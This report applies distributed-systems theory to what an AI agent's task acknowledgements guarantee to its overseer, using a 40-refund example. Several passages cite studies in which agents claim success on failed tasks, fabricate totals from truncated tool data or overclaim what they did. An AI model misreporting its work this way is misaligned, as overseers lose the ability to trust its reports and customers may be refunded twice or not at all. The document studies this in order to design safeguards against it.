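# What an AI agent's acknowledgement of a task should guarantee to its overseer

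## What an overseer learns from an agent's messages

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools. Its overseer is the person or program that assigns the task and relies on what comes back. Overseers rarely watch the work itself. They read messages such as "I'll do it", "working on it", "done" or "I couldn't do it". In this report, an acknowledgement is any message from the agent's side about the status of a task, including a refusal or a report of failure.

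The problem of what to conclude from an acknowledgement predates language models. It comes from the study of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by sending messages over a network that can fail. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of agents have the same basic structure. Each agent has only a partial view, learns about the others through messages, works at the same time as they do, and can fail. An agent and its overseer fit most of that description too. The paper also notes that agents differ from classical distributed systems because they write in ambiguous natural language instead of the fixed messages of a network protocol. Their failures can also be errors of meaning that occur with some probability, while the classical theory usually assumes a few well-defined ways to fail.

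### Messages, tool calls and effects

A language model acts on the world only through other software. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the process: the model writes a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result is returned to the conversation. A tool call is the request together with its result or error. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that runs tool calls, stores state and passes messages on. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a commercial design in which the runtime has separate parts: a harness that calls the model, a sandbox where code executes, and a session log that keeps every model call, tool call and result in order.

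An effect is a change in the world outside the agent, such as a refund paid or a file written. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out that agents produce effects mostly through tool calls, but a call doesn't guarantee an effect. A payment company's server can refuse a refund request. It can also pay the refund and then lose the reply. The agent's message to the overseer is even less direct evidence of the effect, because the model writes it from whatever results reached the conversation. The effect, the tool's reply and the agent's message can therefore all differ, and the overseer usually sees only the message.

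Programs that oversee agents are in no better position than people who do. *PCM* (2026) proposes that messages between agents carry their own evidence. It opens with an example in which agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on an order, and says that a colleague approved the refund and that the tests passed. B has no evidence for these claims beyond A's message. If A's model reported a failed tool call as a success, B still pays the refund.

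### Forty refunds

Suppose that a shop has overcharged 40 customers, and a manager tells an agent to refund each of them and email each of them about it. The task needs 80 effects in two systems that the agent does not control, the payment provider's ledger and the mail server. The manager also states an end condition: the ledger holds exactly one refund of the right amount for each of the 40 customers, and the mail server has accepted one email to each. (Whether the customers read the emails is left out on purpose, since nobody at the shop could check it.)

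Five terms describe where such a task can stand.

- *Accepted*: the agent's side has recorded the task durably, in storage that survives a crash, and has taken on a duty to report the outcome. No customer has any money yet.
- *Attempted*: the agent's side has started an action, say the refund to customer 17, and nobody has yet established whether it took effect.
- *Completed*: somebody, or some program, has checked the end condition and it holds. All 80 effects exist.
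- *Partly completed*: some effects exist and others do not. Perhaps 31 customers have a refund and an email, six have a refund and no email, and three have nothing.
- *Unknown outcome*: the agent's side attempted an action and cannot yet say whether it took effect.

Every action counts as attempted for a moment, which is fine. For reporting purposes, the outcome becomes unknown when the reply that should have settled it doesn't arrive or is inconclusive. A task can also be in more than one of these conditions at once. For example, 36 refunds may be in the ledger and three missing from it, while the outcome of customer 17's refund is unknown.

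*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, all common in distributed systems. A request can time out after the server has started or even finished the action. A check made too soon can return old data, so an existing refund appears to be missing. An operation with several parts can partly fail while the server returns HTTP 200, the web's standard success code. If the agent submits all 40 refunds as one batch and the provider rejects three, the first response it receives may still be a success code.

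Suppose the manager assigns the task at nine o'clock and receives the reply "OK". If the runtime sent it when it queued the task, "OK" means accepted. If the agent sent it after submitting 40 refund requests, it means attempted. If the agent also read the ledger and the mail log before replying, it means completed. A manager who mistakes "accepted" for "completed" closes 40 complaints from people who have not been paid. With the opposite mistake, the manager may hear nothing more, assign the task again and pay everyone twice.

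A more exact word helps less than one might hope, because the model must interpret that word too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of whether agents can report their progress reliably, describes an experiment that took away a model's tools and reassigned responsibility for the task. The paper warns that a model in this position may read the status COMPLETED as "nothing remains for this assistant" rather than "the user's task is finished". An agent that loses access to the payment system at customer 23 could report COMPLETED under that reading without contradicting itself.

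An agent can also wrongly report that a task failed. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a set of experiments on the interfaces between agents and tools, distinguishes the reported result from the actual state of the world, and counts a response as an error if it reports failure or uncertainty when the requested state already holds. This error is expensive for refunds, since the natural reaction to a reported failure is to try again, which may issue a second refund.

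### The end-to-end argument

The classic account of which component can truthfully acknowledge what comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Their subject was where designers should put functions such as error checking: inside the network, or in the applications that use it. The main example is "careful file transfer", moving a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file and hands it to the network, which carries it in packets to B, where another program writes it to disk. Five things can go wrong:

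1. The disk at A returns bad data, although the file was fine when A stored it.
2. Software at either end makes a mistake while buffering or copying.
3. A processor or its memory has a passing error during that copying.
4. The network drops a packet, changes some of its bits or delivers it twice.
5. Either computer crashes partway, having done an unknown amount of the work, "perhaps all" of it.

Saltzer and colleagues think reinforcing every step separately is not worthwhile, because doing everything several times is wasteful when faults are rare, and because guarding against the second threat would require every program involved to be correct, including many written by other people. They propose a check at the end instead. The file carries a checksum, a short value computed from its contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents change. After the transfer, the program on B reads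 the new copy back from B's disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. The application declares the transfer done only if the two values match, and otherwise starts again.

A flawless network would remove the fourth threat but leave the other four, so the application would still need its final check. With that check, the result is correct even if the network is unreliable. A more reliable network reduces retries, which can make transfers much faster, particularly for long files.

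Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at M.I.T. that verified each packet on every hop between gateways. Application programmers took this to mean that transmission was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

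Early computer systems also sent acknowledgements of limited use. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, returned a packet named "Request For Next Message" whenever it delivered a message to a computer. The network could use this receipt to control congestion, but it was never very helpful to applications. Much can go wrong between delivery and action, so a program that sends a request needs a reply of "I did it" or "I didn't", which only the target application can provide. Even earlier, the M.I.T. time-sharing system CTSS printed "wait" each time a user entered a command. While crashes were frequent, this had some value as reassurance that the system was still running. An agent's "working on it" has roughly the same value today.

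In an intermediate arrangement, the receiving computer can accept responsibility, along with the message, for making sure that the application acts on it. This is close to "accepted" as defined above. Saltzer and colleagues say this removes the need for a final acknowledgement in some applications. The final acknowledgement is still needed where the application may fail or refuse, or where one action should happen only if others succeed elsewhere (that case calls for a protocol known as two-phase commit). The refund task can fail in many ways, so the manager still needs the later report.

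Applying the argument to agents depends on finding the right ends, and Saltzer and colleagues warn that this takes care. The far end here is the payment provider's ledger, where the money moves, rather than the agent the manager talks to. The model and the runtime sit between the manager and the ledger, much as the faulty gateway sat between two computers, so "done" from the model is an intermediate acknowledgement unless somebody has looked at the ledger. The equivalent of the checksum comparison is to read the refunds back from the ledger and match them against the manager's list. The payment provider cannot do this alone. It can confirm each refund it paid, but it does not know that the manager wanted 40 of them, so the check also needs the end condition.

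In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Blumenthal and Clark, who co-wrote the original 1984 paper, note that the earlier paper assumed without saying so that the computers at each end could be trusted. If one of them deliberately corrupts the file and returns the checksum of the correct version, comparing checksums may not reveal the corruption. They suggest replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", which means putting each function at a point where the people who depend on it can trust it to be done properly. This seems the better version of the rule for an overseer, because if an agent pays the refunds and then reports the contents of the ledger in its own words, the manager still has only the agent's word that the refunds were paid.

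### Kinds of failure

Engineers classify failures by what the failed component does, because that determines what the other components can still rely on. Four kinds of failure can occur in the refund task.

A component that crashes works correctly until it stops, for example when the machine hosting the runtime loses power after customer 17. Lecture notes from UNSW, a university in Sydney, call a crash "fail-stop" if clients can detect it and "fail-silent" if they can't. A lost message is a request or reply that never arrives, as when the provider pays customer 17 but its confirmation is lost. A late reply is correct but arrives after the expected time, perhaps ten minutes after the agent gave up waiting. A component that behaves arbitrarily may do anything, including sending false reports, such as an agent reporting 40 refunds when the ledger holds 37.

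Arbitrary failure is usually called "Byzantine", after the army in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's thought experiment, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things. Three generals cannot do this if one of them is a traitor. If the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat, the first lieutenant cannot tell which of the two is lying.

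Most classical protocols for agreement and transactions assume only milder failures than traitors. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, assume that a failed process stops and "does not perform incorrect actions", and that the network may lose or duplicate messages but never corrupts them undetected. This is a sensible approximation for a database server running well-tested code, and it also requires fewer processes. By Gray and Lamport's count, agreement despite *F* stopped processes takes 2*F* + 1 processes in total, while Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, unless the messages carry unforgeable signatures.

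Gray and Lamport assume that a message may be missing or late but is never false, which does not hold for a language model. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in controlled ways. In one of their examples, a read returns only half the rows of a table, and the agent reports "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000 when the true figure is $48,750. The tool call returned normally, so the agent took the truncated data as valid and based its answer on it. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". Explicit refusals such as "permission denied" mostly led agents to report the failure honestly, which makes sense because an error message is hard to mistake for data.

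Other studies find false reports in different kinds of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, on one set of tasks, agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of the cases where they failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's final report does not reliably show what it did.

A Byzantine fault does not require treachery. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) includes in the category agents that follow the protocol faithfully but send wrong information because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. It assumes that other agents cannot tell them from adversaries. So an overseer can allow for false reports without first deciding whether the model is lying.

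*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design in which several agents vote on each step, instead treats model errors as crash faults, "incorrect but not adversarial", so that it can work with 2*f* + 1 agents where Byzantine protocols need 3*f* + 1. Having 2*f* + 1 agents can be enough, because if a reliable program counts the votes, *f* + 1 right answers will outvote *f* wrong ones. But "crash fault" seems the wrong label, because a crashed process sends nothing, whereas an overseer may believe a wrong answer. Voting also works only if errors stay in the minority, and agents that all read the same truncated table may well make the same mistake. The refund task has only one agent, so voting can't correct its errors.

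An overseer needs to assume the fourth kind of failure only for the sentences the model writes. The runtime, the ledger and the mail server are ordinary software, for which the milder assumptions are about as reasonable as ever.

### Safety and liveness

In an asynchronous system, messages can take arbitrarily long and components can run at any speed, so one side can't tell from silence alone whether the other has failed or is just slow. Requirements for such a system divide into safety, meaning that some bad thing never happens, and liveness, meaning that some good thing eventually happens. For acknowledgements, safety means that the agent's side reports nothing false, and liveness means that it eventually reports something.

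Gärtner's *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* illustrates safety and liveness with a road junction, where two lights must never be green at once (safety) and every waiting car must eventually get through (liveness). Lights that stay red forever meet only the safety requirement, as does an agent that never reports. An agent that immediately answers "done" to everything meets only the liveness requirement.

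Safety and liveness properties also fail differently. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety so that a violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can repair it, whereas with liveness the good thing always remains possible. If the agent reports 40 refunds at ten past three and the ledger holds 37, the breach can be traced to a specific message and time. If the manager has heard nothing since nine, nobody can point to a breach, however late it gets, because the report might still come. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property. If the agent must "report by noon, even if only to say that the outcome is unknown", the manager can tell at one minute past noon whether the agent's side has kept to it.

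## What an agent takes on when it accepts a task

The duty to report by noon has to begin somewhere, and it begins when the agent's side accepts the task. But "accepted" can commit the agent's side to very different things. From weakest to strongest, it can mean:

1. The message arrived.
2. The agent's side has stored the task, and the record will survive a crash.
3. The agent has the means and permission to try. It can reach the payment provider, its credentials allow refunds, and the shop's account holds enough money.
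4. The agent's side will report the outcome by a deadline.
5. The task will succeed, so that all 80 effects exist at the end.

Arrival and storage are facts about the agent's own side, and the runtime can check both before it replies. The model can't, because it has only the text of the conversation to go on. So the runtime should send the acceptance, and only after the write to storage has succeeded. (The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, has a similar rule about creating a task durably before replying.)

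The runtime can also check whether the agent has the means and permission to do the task, but the result goes out of date. For example, a credential that works at nine may expire at ten. When the agent accepts the task, it can honestly report what the runtime checked and when, and it should also report what the runtime didn't check.

An agent that accepts the refund task cannot honestly guarantee success, because success depends on the payment provider and the mail server. A database comes closer to a guarantee when it votes "prepared" in two-phase commit, because it has already done the work that might have forced it to refuse. An agent's reply of "I'll refund all 40 customers" sounds like a promise of success, but the agent has done no comparable work before making it.

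A deadline for the report is also a promise about the future, but the agent's side can mostly keep it without relying on others, because the report doesn't have to announce success. At noon, a timer can send "outcome unknown for customer 17" regardless of what the provider did. A dead runtime or a broken network can still prevent the report, so when the agent accepts the task, it should also say what the manager should conclude if no report arrives by noon.

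### HTTP 202 and SMTP 250

Two Internet standards give "accepted" precise meanings, and they are far apart.

A web server can return the HTTP status code 202 (Accepted) to accept a request for later processing. The HTTP standard describes this reply as "intentionally noncommittal". The server may never act on the request, and may disallow it when processing begins. The code lets a server pass a request to another process, such as a daily batch job, without holding the connection open until the job finishes. HTTP has no way to send a second status code afterwards, so the reply should describe the current status and point to a status monitor that estimates when the server will finish.

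An HTTP 202 (Accepted) response guarantees little more than that the server received the request. If the server sent the manager a 202 and lost the task five minutes later, it would not have violated the definition of a 202.

Email is stricter. Mail servers pass messages along using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), and the rules are in Klensin's *RFC 5321* (2008). The sending program transmits the message and ends it with a line containing a single full stop. If the server answers with code 250, it has accepted responsibility. It must deliver the message, retry for a reasonable time if the obstacle is temporary, or notify the original sender that delivery failed. It must not lose the message for "frivolous" reasons, and Klensin's examples of these are a later crash of the machine and a predictable shortage of resources. (A later revision, the IETF's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*,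 consolidates and clarifies the specification, and has approval as an Internet Standard.)

So a 250 reply means that the server must store the message durably and report any failure to deliver it. It doesn't guarantee delivery, because some failures after acceptance are unavoidable, for instance when the server is only a relay with no immediate access to the system that delivers the mail. The code's standard label, "Requested mail action okay, completed", is confusing because the completed action is the handover to the server, not the delivery.

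The duty to report is also fairly loose. Servers should generally wait at least half an hour between attempts and keep trying for at least four or five days before giving up. The 250 reply doesn't require the server to report success, so a sender who hears nothing can't tell whether the message was delivered, the server is still retrying, or a failure notice was lost. Klensin concedes that operators drop some mail without telling anyone because they receive so much junk, and calls the practice "extremely dangerous".

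The refund task has this problem because forty 250 replies are enough to meet the email half of its end condition. The agent can truthfully report completion at eleven on Monday, and customer 8's email can still bounce on Friday. The bounce notice goes to the email's return address, so someone at the shop should read that mailbox.

SMTP also lets a client ask a server to verify an address. A server that has disabled such checks must answer 252, which means that it cannot verify the address but will accept the message and attempt delivery. It must not answer 250 after checking only the address's syntax. An agent that hasn't tested its permission to issue refunds needs a similar reply, meaning that it will attempt the task but hasn't verified that it can issue the refund.

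### Acknowledging before or after the work

Suppose the shop's managers put their tasks into a message queue, a program that stores each task until a worker acknowledges it and then deletes it. Here, a worker is a runtime together with the model it calls. If a worker stops responding before it acknowledges a task, the queue gives the task to another worker.

Suppose a task is to pay 40 refunds. If the runtime acknowledges the task first and crashes before doing the work, the queue has already deleted the task, no customer has been refunded, and the agent has no record of the task. If the runtime pays all 40 refunds first and crashes before acknowledging, the queue still holds the task and gives it to a second worker, which pays everyone again.

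Reordering the steps doesn't help, because the queue and the payment ledger are separate systems and a crash can always happen after one changes and before the other does. Engineers call the first arrangement at-most-once delivery and the second at-least-once. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent communication protocols, treats at-least-once as the default for reliable transport. It describes at-most-once as the result of discarding duplicates using idempotency keys, identifiers that let a repeated request take effect only once.

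Email has the same gap. A server may have accepted a message before the client receives the 250 reply confirming it, and a client that gives up waiting will send the message again. Klensin therefore asks clients to wait at least ten minutes for this reply and requires servers to keep the delay short.

The delay stays short because the server acknowledges custody of the message and can deliver it later. A runtime can do the same with tasks. It copies the task into its own durable record, acknowledges it to the queue, and then starts work. If the runtime crashes between copying and acknowledging, it will receive a second copy of the task, which it can recognise by its identifier and discard before the agent pays anyone. The agent could still pay a customer twice, but if it pays customers one at a time and the runtime records each result, a crash leaves one refund in doubt instead of 40.

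### Refusing, agreeing and failing

An agent may refuse a task, but its refusal should guarantee that the task has had no effect and that the agent's side will not produce one later. SMTP has a similar rule for mail. A server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its operator, but once it has answered the message text with an error code, it must not try to deliver that message later. The client remains responsible for the message and can make other arrangements without the risk that the first server will also deliver it. Likewise, if an agent's refusal carries this guarantee, the manager can hand the refunds to a colleague straight away.

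SMTP also separates temporary refusals, which the client may retry, from permanent ones, which a person should look at first. An agent should make the same distinction between "the payment system is down until ten" and "my account may not issue refunds." A refusal can also cover only part of a task. A mail server with a limit on recipients should reject the addresses above the limit rather than accept them and silently discard some. Likewise, an agent that is asked for 40 refunds but may issue only 25 a day should name the 15 customers it is leaving out before it starts.

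The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, standardised messages of this kind long before language model agents existed. In the FIPA (2002) request protocol, one agent asks another to perform an action, and the other answers *refuse* or *agree*. It may skip *agree* if the action is very quick. After agreeing, it must eventually send *failure*, *inform-done*, or *inform-result*, which reports both completion and the results. Every message carries an identifier for the exchange, so both agents know which request it belongs to.

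A companion library of message types, also from FIPA (2002), defines what the receiver may believe:

- *Agree* means that the sender intends to perform the action, possibly under a condition. In FIPA's example, an agent agrees to deliver a box but gives the job low priority.
- *Refuse* means that the action has not been done and that the sender considers it infeasible, for a stated reason such as insufficient funds.
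- *Failure* means that the sender attempted a feasible action and "the action has not been done".
- *Not-understood* means that nothing happened as a result of the message. It is the only message type that every compliant agent must implement.

These definitions don't cover two possible outcomes of the refund task. If the confirmation for customer 17 got lost, the agent can't honestly send *inform-done*, nor can it send *failure*, which entitles the manager to believe there was no refund. Neither message fits if the agent made 37 of the 40 refunds, unless it reports on each customer separately. FIPA explicitly leaves such "real world issues" aside, including asynchrony and unexpected termination. A usable version for current agents would add messages for "partly completed" and "unknown outcome".

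In FIPA's Contract Net protocol, adapted from earlier work by Smith and Davis, agents negotiate before they commit to a task. An initiator sends several agents a call for proposals that describes the task and sets a deadline for replies, so that one unresponsive agent can't keep it waiting forever. Each agent refuses or makes a proposal, which can include terms such as a price or a finishing time. Once the initiator accepts a proposal, the agent that made it is committed to performing the task and must later report completion or failure. A manager with only one agent has no proposals to compare, but can still follow the same order, with the agent stating its terms and the manager accepting them before any work starts.

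FIPA's standards never reached the scale of the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes today's lighter protocols as a direct response to the limitations of earlier, more formal approaches, including FIPA's complexity. That seems a fair reason not to revive the standards in full, though the four replies are worth keeping.

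### Commitments between a debtor and a creditor

FIPA's *agree* reports an intention, which the manager cannot inspect. FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to its definitions. The computer scientist Munindar Singh worked instead with social commitments, which others can track because they hold between two parties. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) sets out the main operations on these commitments.

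The usual notation is C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). As *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* explains it, the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. One commitment in the refund task might be:

C(agent's side, manager, the manager confirms the list, the manager has a truthful report by noon)

The commitment is conditional until the manager confirms the list. After that it is "detached", and the agent's side owes the report outright. Delivering the report discharges the commitment. If the manager can no longer confirm the list, the commitment expires. The manager can also release the agent's side from it. If the agent's side cancels, this terminates the commitment while it is still conditional but violates it once the manager has confirmed the list.

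Lecture slides by Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, describe two more ways to change the parties to a commitment. A debtor can delegate to a new debtor but remains ultimately responsible, so an agent that passes the emails to a second agent still owes the manager the report. A creditor can assign the commitment to someone else, so a manager whose shift ends at eleven can have the report go to a colleague.

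The strength of an acceptance depends on its consequent. If the consequent is "the ledger holds 40 refunds", an outage at the payment provider would put the agent in violation however well it behaved. The agent could still deliver a truthful report by noon if that were the consequent instead.

The agent also commits to making its report truthful. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* distinguishes a practical commitment, to bring something about, from a dialectical one, to a position on a supposed fact. An agent makes the first kind when it accepts the task and the second when it reports "done". A false "done" at 11:50 meets the deadline but still breaks the commitment to report truthfully.

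### Whether a model's "yes" binds anything

A sceptic can object that an agent's promise binds no one. When a model writes "yes, you'll have a report by noon", those words influence its later behaviour only while they remain in its context, the text the model receives at each call. The runtime may cut old text to make room, or restart the model with an empty context after a crash. The model running at noon then has no record of the promise, even though the manager still has the message and is relying on it.

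This is right about the model, so the debtor should instead be the agent's side as a whole, which in practice means the organisation that operates the runtime. The runtime's durable record should hold the commitment, with the task's identifier, the agreed wording, the deadline and the state of each refund. In Singh's architecture, commitments sit within a "sphere of commitment", the surrounding system that gives them context, and the runtime is the natural candidate for that role.

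Suppose the context disappears after customer 22. The runtime finds the open commitment in its record and starts a new model session from there. If it can't, perhaps because the model provider has an outage, the duty to report still holds even with no model running. A timer can send a report at noon that lists what the record shows and marks everything else as unknown.

The durable record keeps the manager's instructions but doesn't ensure that the model interprets them correctly. A new session may interpret them differently, and if the model misread the task at nine, every later session can repeat the mistake. The model also must not be able to close the record just by reporting that the task is complete, because a false "completed" at half past nine would also cancel the noon report. The task should stay open, and the report should remain due, until somebody has confirmed that the end condition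 has been met.

### Reading the task back

Before it starts, the agent can restate the task's scope, end condition and limits so that the manager can catch a misreading. Repeating the manager's own words doesn't help with this. For example, "I'll refund each customer" could mean refunding the overcharge or the entire purchase. The restatement has to contain something the manager could recognise as wrong, such as a total worked out from the list. A manager who expects about $600 and reads $9,184 will catch the mistake before any refunds go out.

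Current protocols don't help much with this. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 of them and found increasingly mature support for transport, streaming, message formats and lifecycle management, but only limited mechanisms for clarification and verification. Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. The protocols can deliver and parse the instruction correctly but have no built-in step for asking that question, so developers have to add one in prompts, wrappers or application code.

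That finding covers only what protocols define, not how often agents ask for clarification anyway or whether reading tasks back reduces errors. Reading a task back can fail if a busy manager approves the restatement without reading it, or if a model restates the task correctly and then does something else. Still, there is a strong case for trying it on refunds, because a restatement takes seconds to read and 40 wrong payments are hard to recover. For a web search, waiting for confirmation would probably take more time than it saved.

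### An acceptance message for the forty refunds

A full acceptance of the refund task could read as follows.

> I have accepted task R-0412 and stored it at 9:01, but I have not started it. You want me to refund the 40 customers in your list and email each of them. I take "refund" to mean the overcharge, not the whole purchase. The list has 40 different customer numbers, and the refunds total $612.40. The task is complete when the payment ledger holds exactly one refund of the listed amount for each customer and the mail server has accepted one email to each. I will not pay anyone outside the list or send any other email. I will email each customer only after their refund appears in the ledger. If I can't tell whether a refund went through, I will not simply send it again. At 9:02 my credentials allowed refunds of up to $50, which covers the largest on the list ($38.10), and the account balance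 covered the total. I have not checked whether the provider will accept every refund or whether every email address works. I will start when you reply "confirm R-0412". You can stop me later by replying "cancel R-0412", but that will not reverse refunds already paid. By 12:00 you will have a report, whether or not the task is finished, listing each refund and each email as done, not done or unknown. I can't promise that all of them will succeed. If you have not confirmed by then, the report will say that I have not started. If you hear nothing by 12:00, please treat the outcome as unknown and check the ledger before you give this task to anyone else.

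The model should write only the restatement of the task and its limits. The runtime should fill in the status, identifier, times, check results and deadline from its own record, because a model can write "stored at 9:01" when no program has stored anything. The status should come from a short fixed list, like the reply codes in SMTP. Klensin's SMTP specification lets servers reword the text of a reply but requires them to preserve the meaning of its code, so the sending software can normally act on the code alone. A program that oversees the agent could likewise read the status, compare the count and the total with its own figures, and confirm or cancel without interpreting the prose.

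## When a reply is lost: retries and unknown outcomes

The manager replies "confirm R-0412" and the agent starts work. At 9:20, after 16 successful refunds, the runtime sends the request for customer 17 to the payment provider. After thirty seconds without an answer, it stops waiting. The request may never have arrived, in which case customer 17 has not been refunded. The provider may have paid the refund and the network lost the reply. Or the request may still be in a queue at the provider, which will pay it a minute from now.

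The timeout looks the same in each case, so the runtime can't tell the cases apart by examining it more closely. "Attempted" therefore has to be a separate status.

### How much silence reveals

Suppose the network loses 1% of requests and 1% of replies, and the provider immediately pays every refund request that reaches it. Of 10,000 requests, 100 never arrive. The provider pays the other 9,900, and the network loses 99 of the replies. The runtime therefore meets silence 199 times, and in 99 of those cases the customer has the money:

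P(paid | no reply) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0099 / 0.0199 ≈ 50%

Cutting losses from 1% to 0.1% in each direction makes silence about ten times rarer, but when it happens, the request and the reply are still equally likely to have been lost. Those odds depend on how often requests go missing compared with replies, which the runtime usually doesn't know. Silence is also common in long tasks. With 1% losses each way, the chance that at least one of the 40 refunds gets no reply is about 55%.

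Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe the mistakes an agent can make at this point. It may pay customer 17 twice by repeating the refund, or assume the refund succeeded and report the job as done when the customer hasn't been paid. It can also try to cancel the refund by charging the customer again, but if there was no refund, the new charge adds to the original overcharge. Trofimov and Novikov count a blind cancellation as an error even when it turns out well, because the agent had no evidence that there was a refund to cancel.

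They also explain why unknown outcomes are a bigger problem for agents than for databases. In classical transaction processing, the participants run a recovery protocol that settles the outcome, so any doubt is temporary. A third-party tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool provides a way to check it.

### The two generals problem

Sending more acknowledgements doesn't remove the doubt, as a proof about the two generals problem shows. Jim Gray introduced this puzzle in 1978, and Halpern and Moses (1990) call it "coordinated attack" in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Two halves of an army wait on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between. They win if they attack together, but a half that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, whom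 the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A can't know whether the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B can't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A can't know whether that message arrived.

This shows only that the obvious protocol fails, but the proof covers every protocol. Suppose some protocol can lead to an attack and guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all. Let *n* be the smallest number of delivered messages after which an attack can happen.

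1. *n* is not zero, because without any message B doesn't know that A wants to attack.
2. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives.
4. The last message therefore made no difference, and *n* − 1 messages would have been enough. This contradicts the choice of *n* as the smallest number.

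The generals can't attack even if every messenger gets through, because each general has to allow for the possibility that the last messenger didn't.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. Let φ be the fact that customer 17 has a refund. Eφ means that everyone involved knows φ, E²φ means that everyone involved knows Eφ, and so on. The fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if every one of these levels holds. Suppose the agent's side learns of the refund and sends the manager a report. If the report arrives, both know φ, but the agent's side doesn't know that the manager does. If the manager's acknowledgement then arrives, the agent's side knows this, but the manager doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages can produce common knowledge.

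The generals would need all of them, since Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. *Common knowledge revisited* summarises the other half of their argument, that if the network doesn't guarantee delivery, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge anyway. In particular, the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge (*A computer scientist looks at game theory*).

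An overseer faces the generals' problem again when handing over a task. Suppose that at noon the manager wants a colleague to take over customer 17's refund from the agent. The agent should stop trying if and only if the colleague starts. Otherwise, customer 17 may get two refunds because both are trying, or none because neither is. No exchange of messages over an unreliable network can guarantee that the agent's stop and the colleague's start happen together.

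The manager can still have half of the guarantee, which is that the agent and the colleague never both work on the refund (safety). The agent's side stops first and then says so, and the colleague starts only after receiving that message. If the message is lost, the runtime can send it again, but nobody works on the refund until a message gets through, so progress (liveness) depends on eventual delivery. A request that the agent sent before stopping can still take effect, which is a separate problem.

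The manager also doesn't need common knowledge to find out whether customer 17 has a refund. If the refund appears in the ledger, the manager can find it there, whether or not the agent knows that the manager looked.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A queue can deliver a task at most once or at least once. The same terms describe how often an action takes effect when the caller may have to retry:

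- *At most once*: the runtime sends the request a single time and never repeats it. Customer 17 gets one refund or none.
- *At least once*: the runtime repeats the request until it gets a reply. Customer 17 gets one refund or more.
- *Exactly once*: customer 17 gets one refund, whatever the network lost and whichever machines crashed along the way.

The two generals problem doesn't rule out exactly-once execution. The runtime can repeat the request any number of times, provided that the receiver recognises the repeats and doesn't act on them. One request and one reply must eventually get through, but neither side has to know which message was the last to arrive.

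Some actions, which engineers call idempotent, are harmless to repeat. Setting a customer's address to "12 Oak Street" twice leaves the same address as setting it once. But idempotence isn't quite enough for exactly-once execution. *Paper review* (2016), a blog post about a system called RIFL, quotes the slogan "at least once + idempotence != exactly-once". Suppose the agent sets the address to Oak Street and the reply is lost. If the customer then moves and changes the address to Elm Street, the agent's retry will change it back. To prevent this, the receiver has to recognise the retry as an old request.

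The network can't detect a duplicate request when the application itself sends the repeat, because it handles the two as different messages. Saltzer and colleagues pointed this out in 1984, giving the example of a user who gets no response from a time-sharing computer and logs in a second time.

### Idempotency keys

The receiver can recognise a repeat if the caller attaches an idempotency key to the request. For customer 17 this works as follows.

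1. Before sending anything, the runtime creates a key for this refund, say "R-0412/17/refund", and saves it in its durable record.
2. It sends the refund request with the key.
3. The provider looks up the key. If the key is new, the provider pays the refund and stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the runtime sends the same request with the same key.
5. The provider finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

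*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof that this works. All copies of the request carry the same key, so at most one of them has an effect, and repeating the request until a reply arrives ensures that at least one does. The proof also covers a request stuck in a queue, because if the retry overtakes it, the original does nothing when it arrives.

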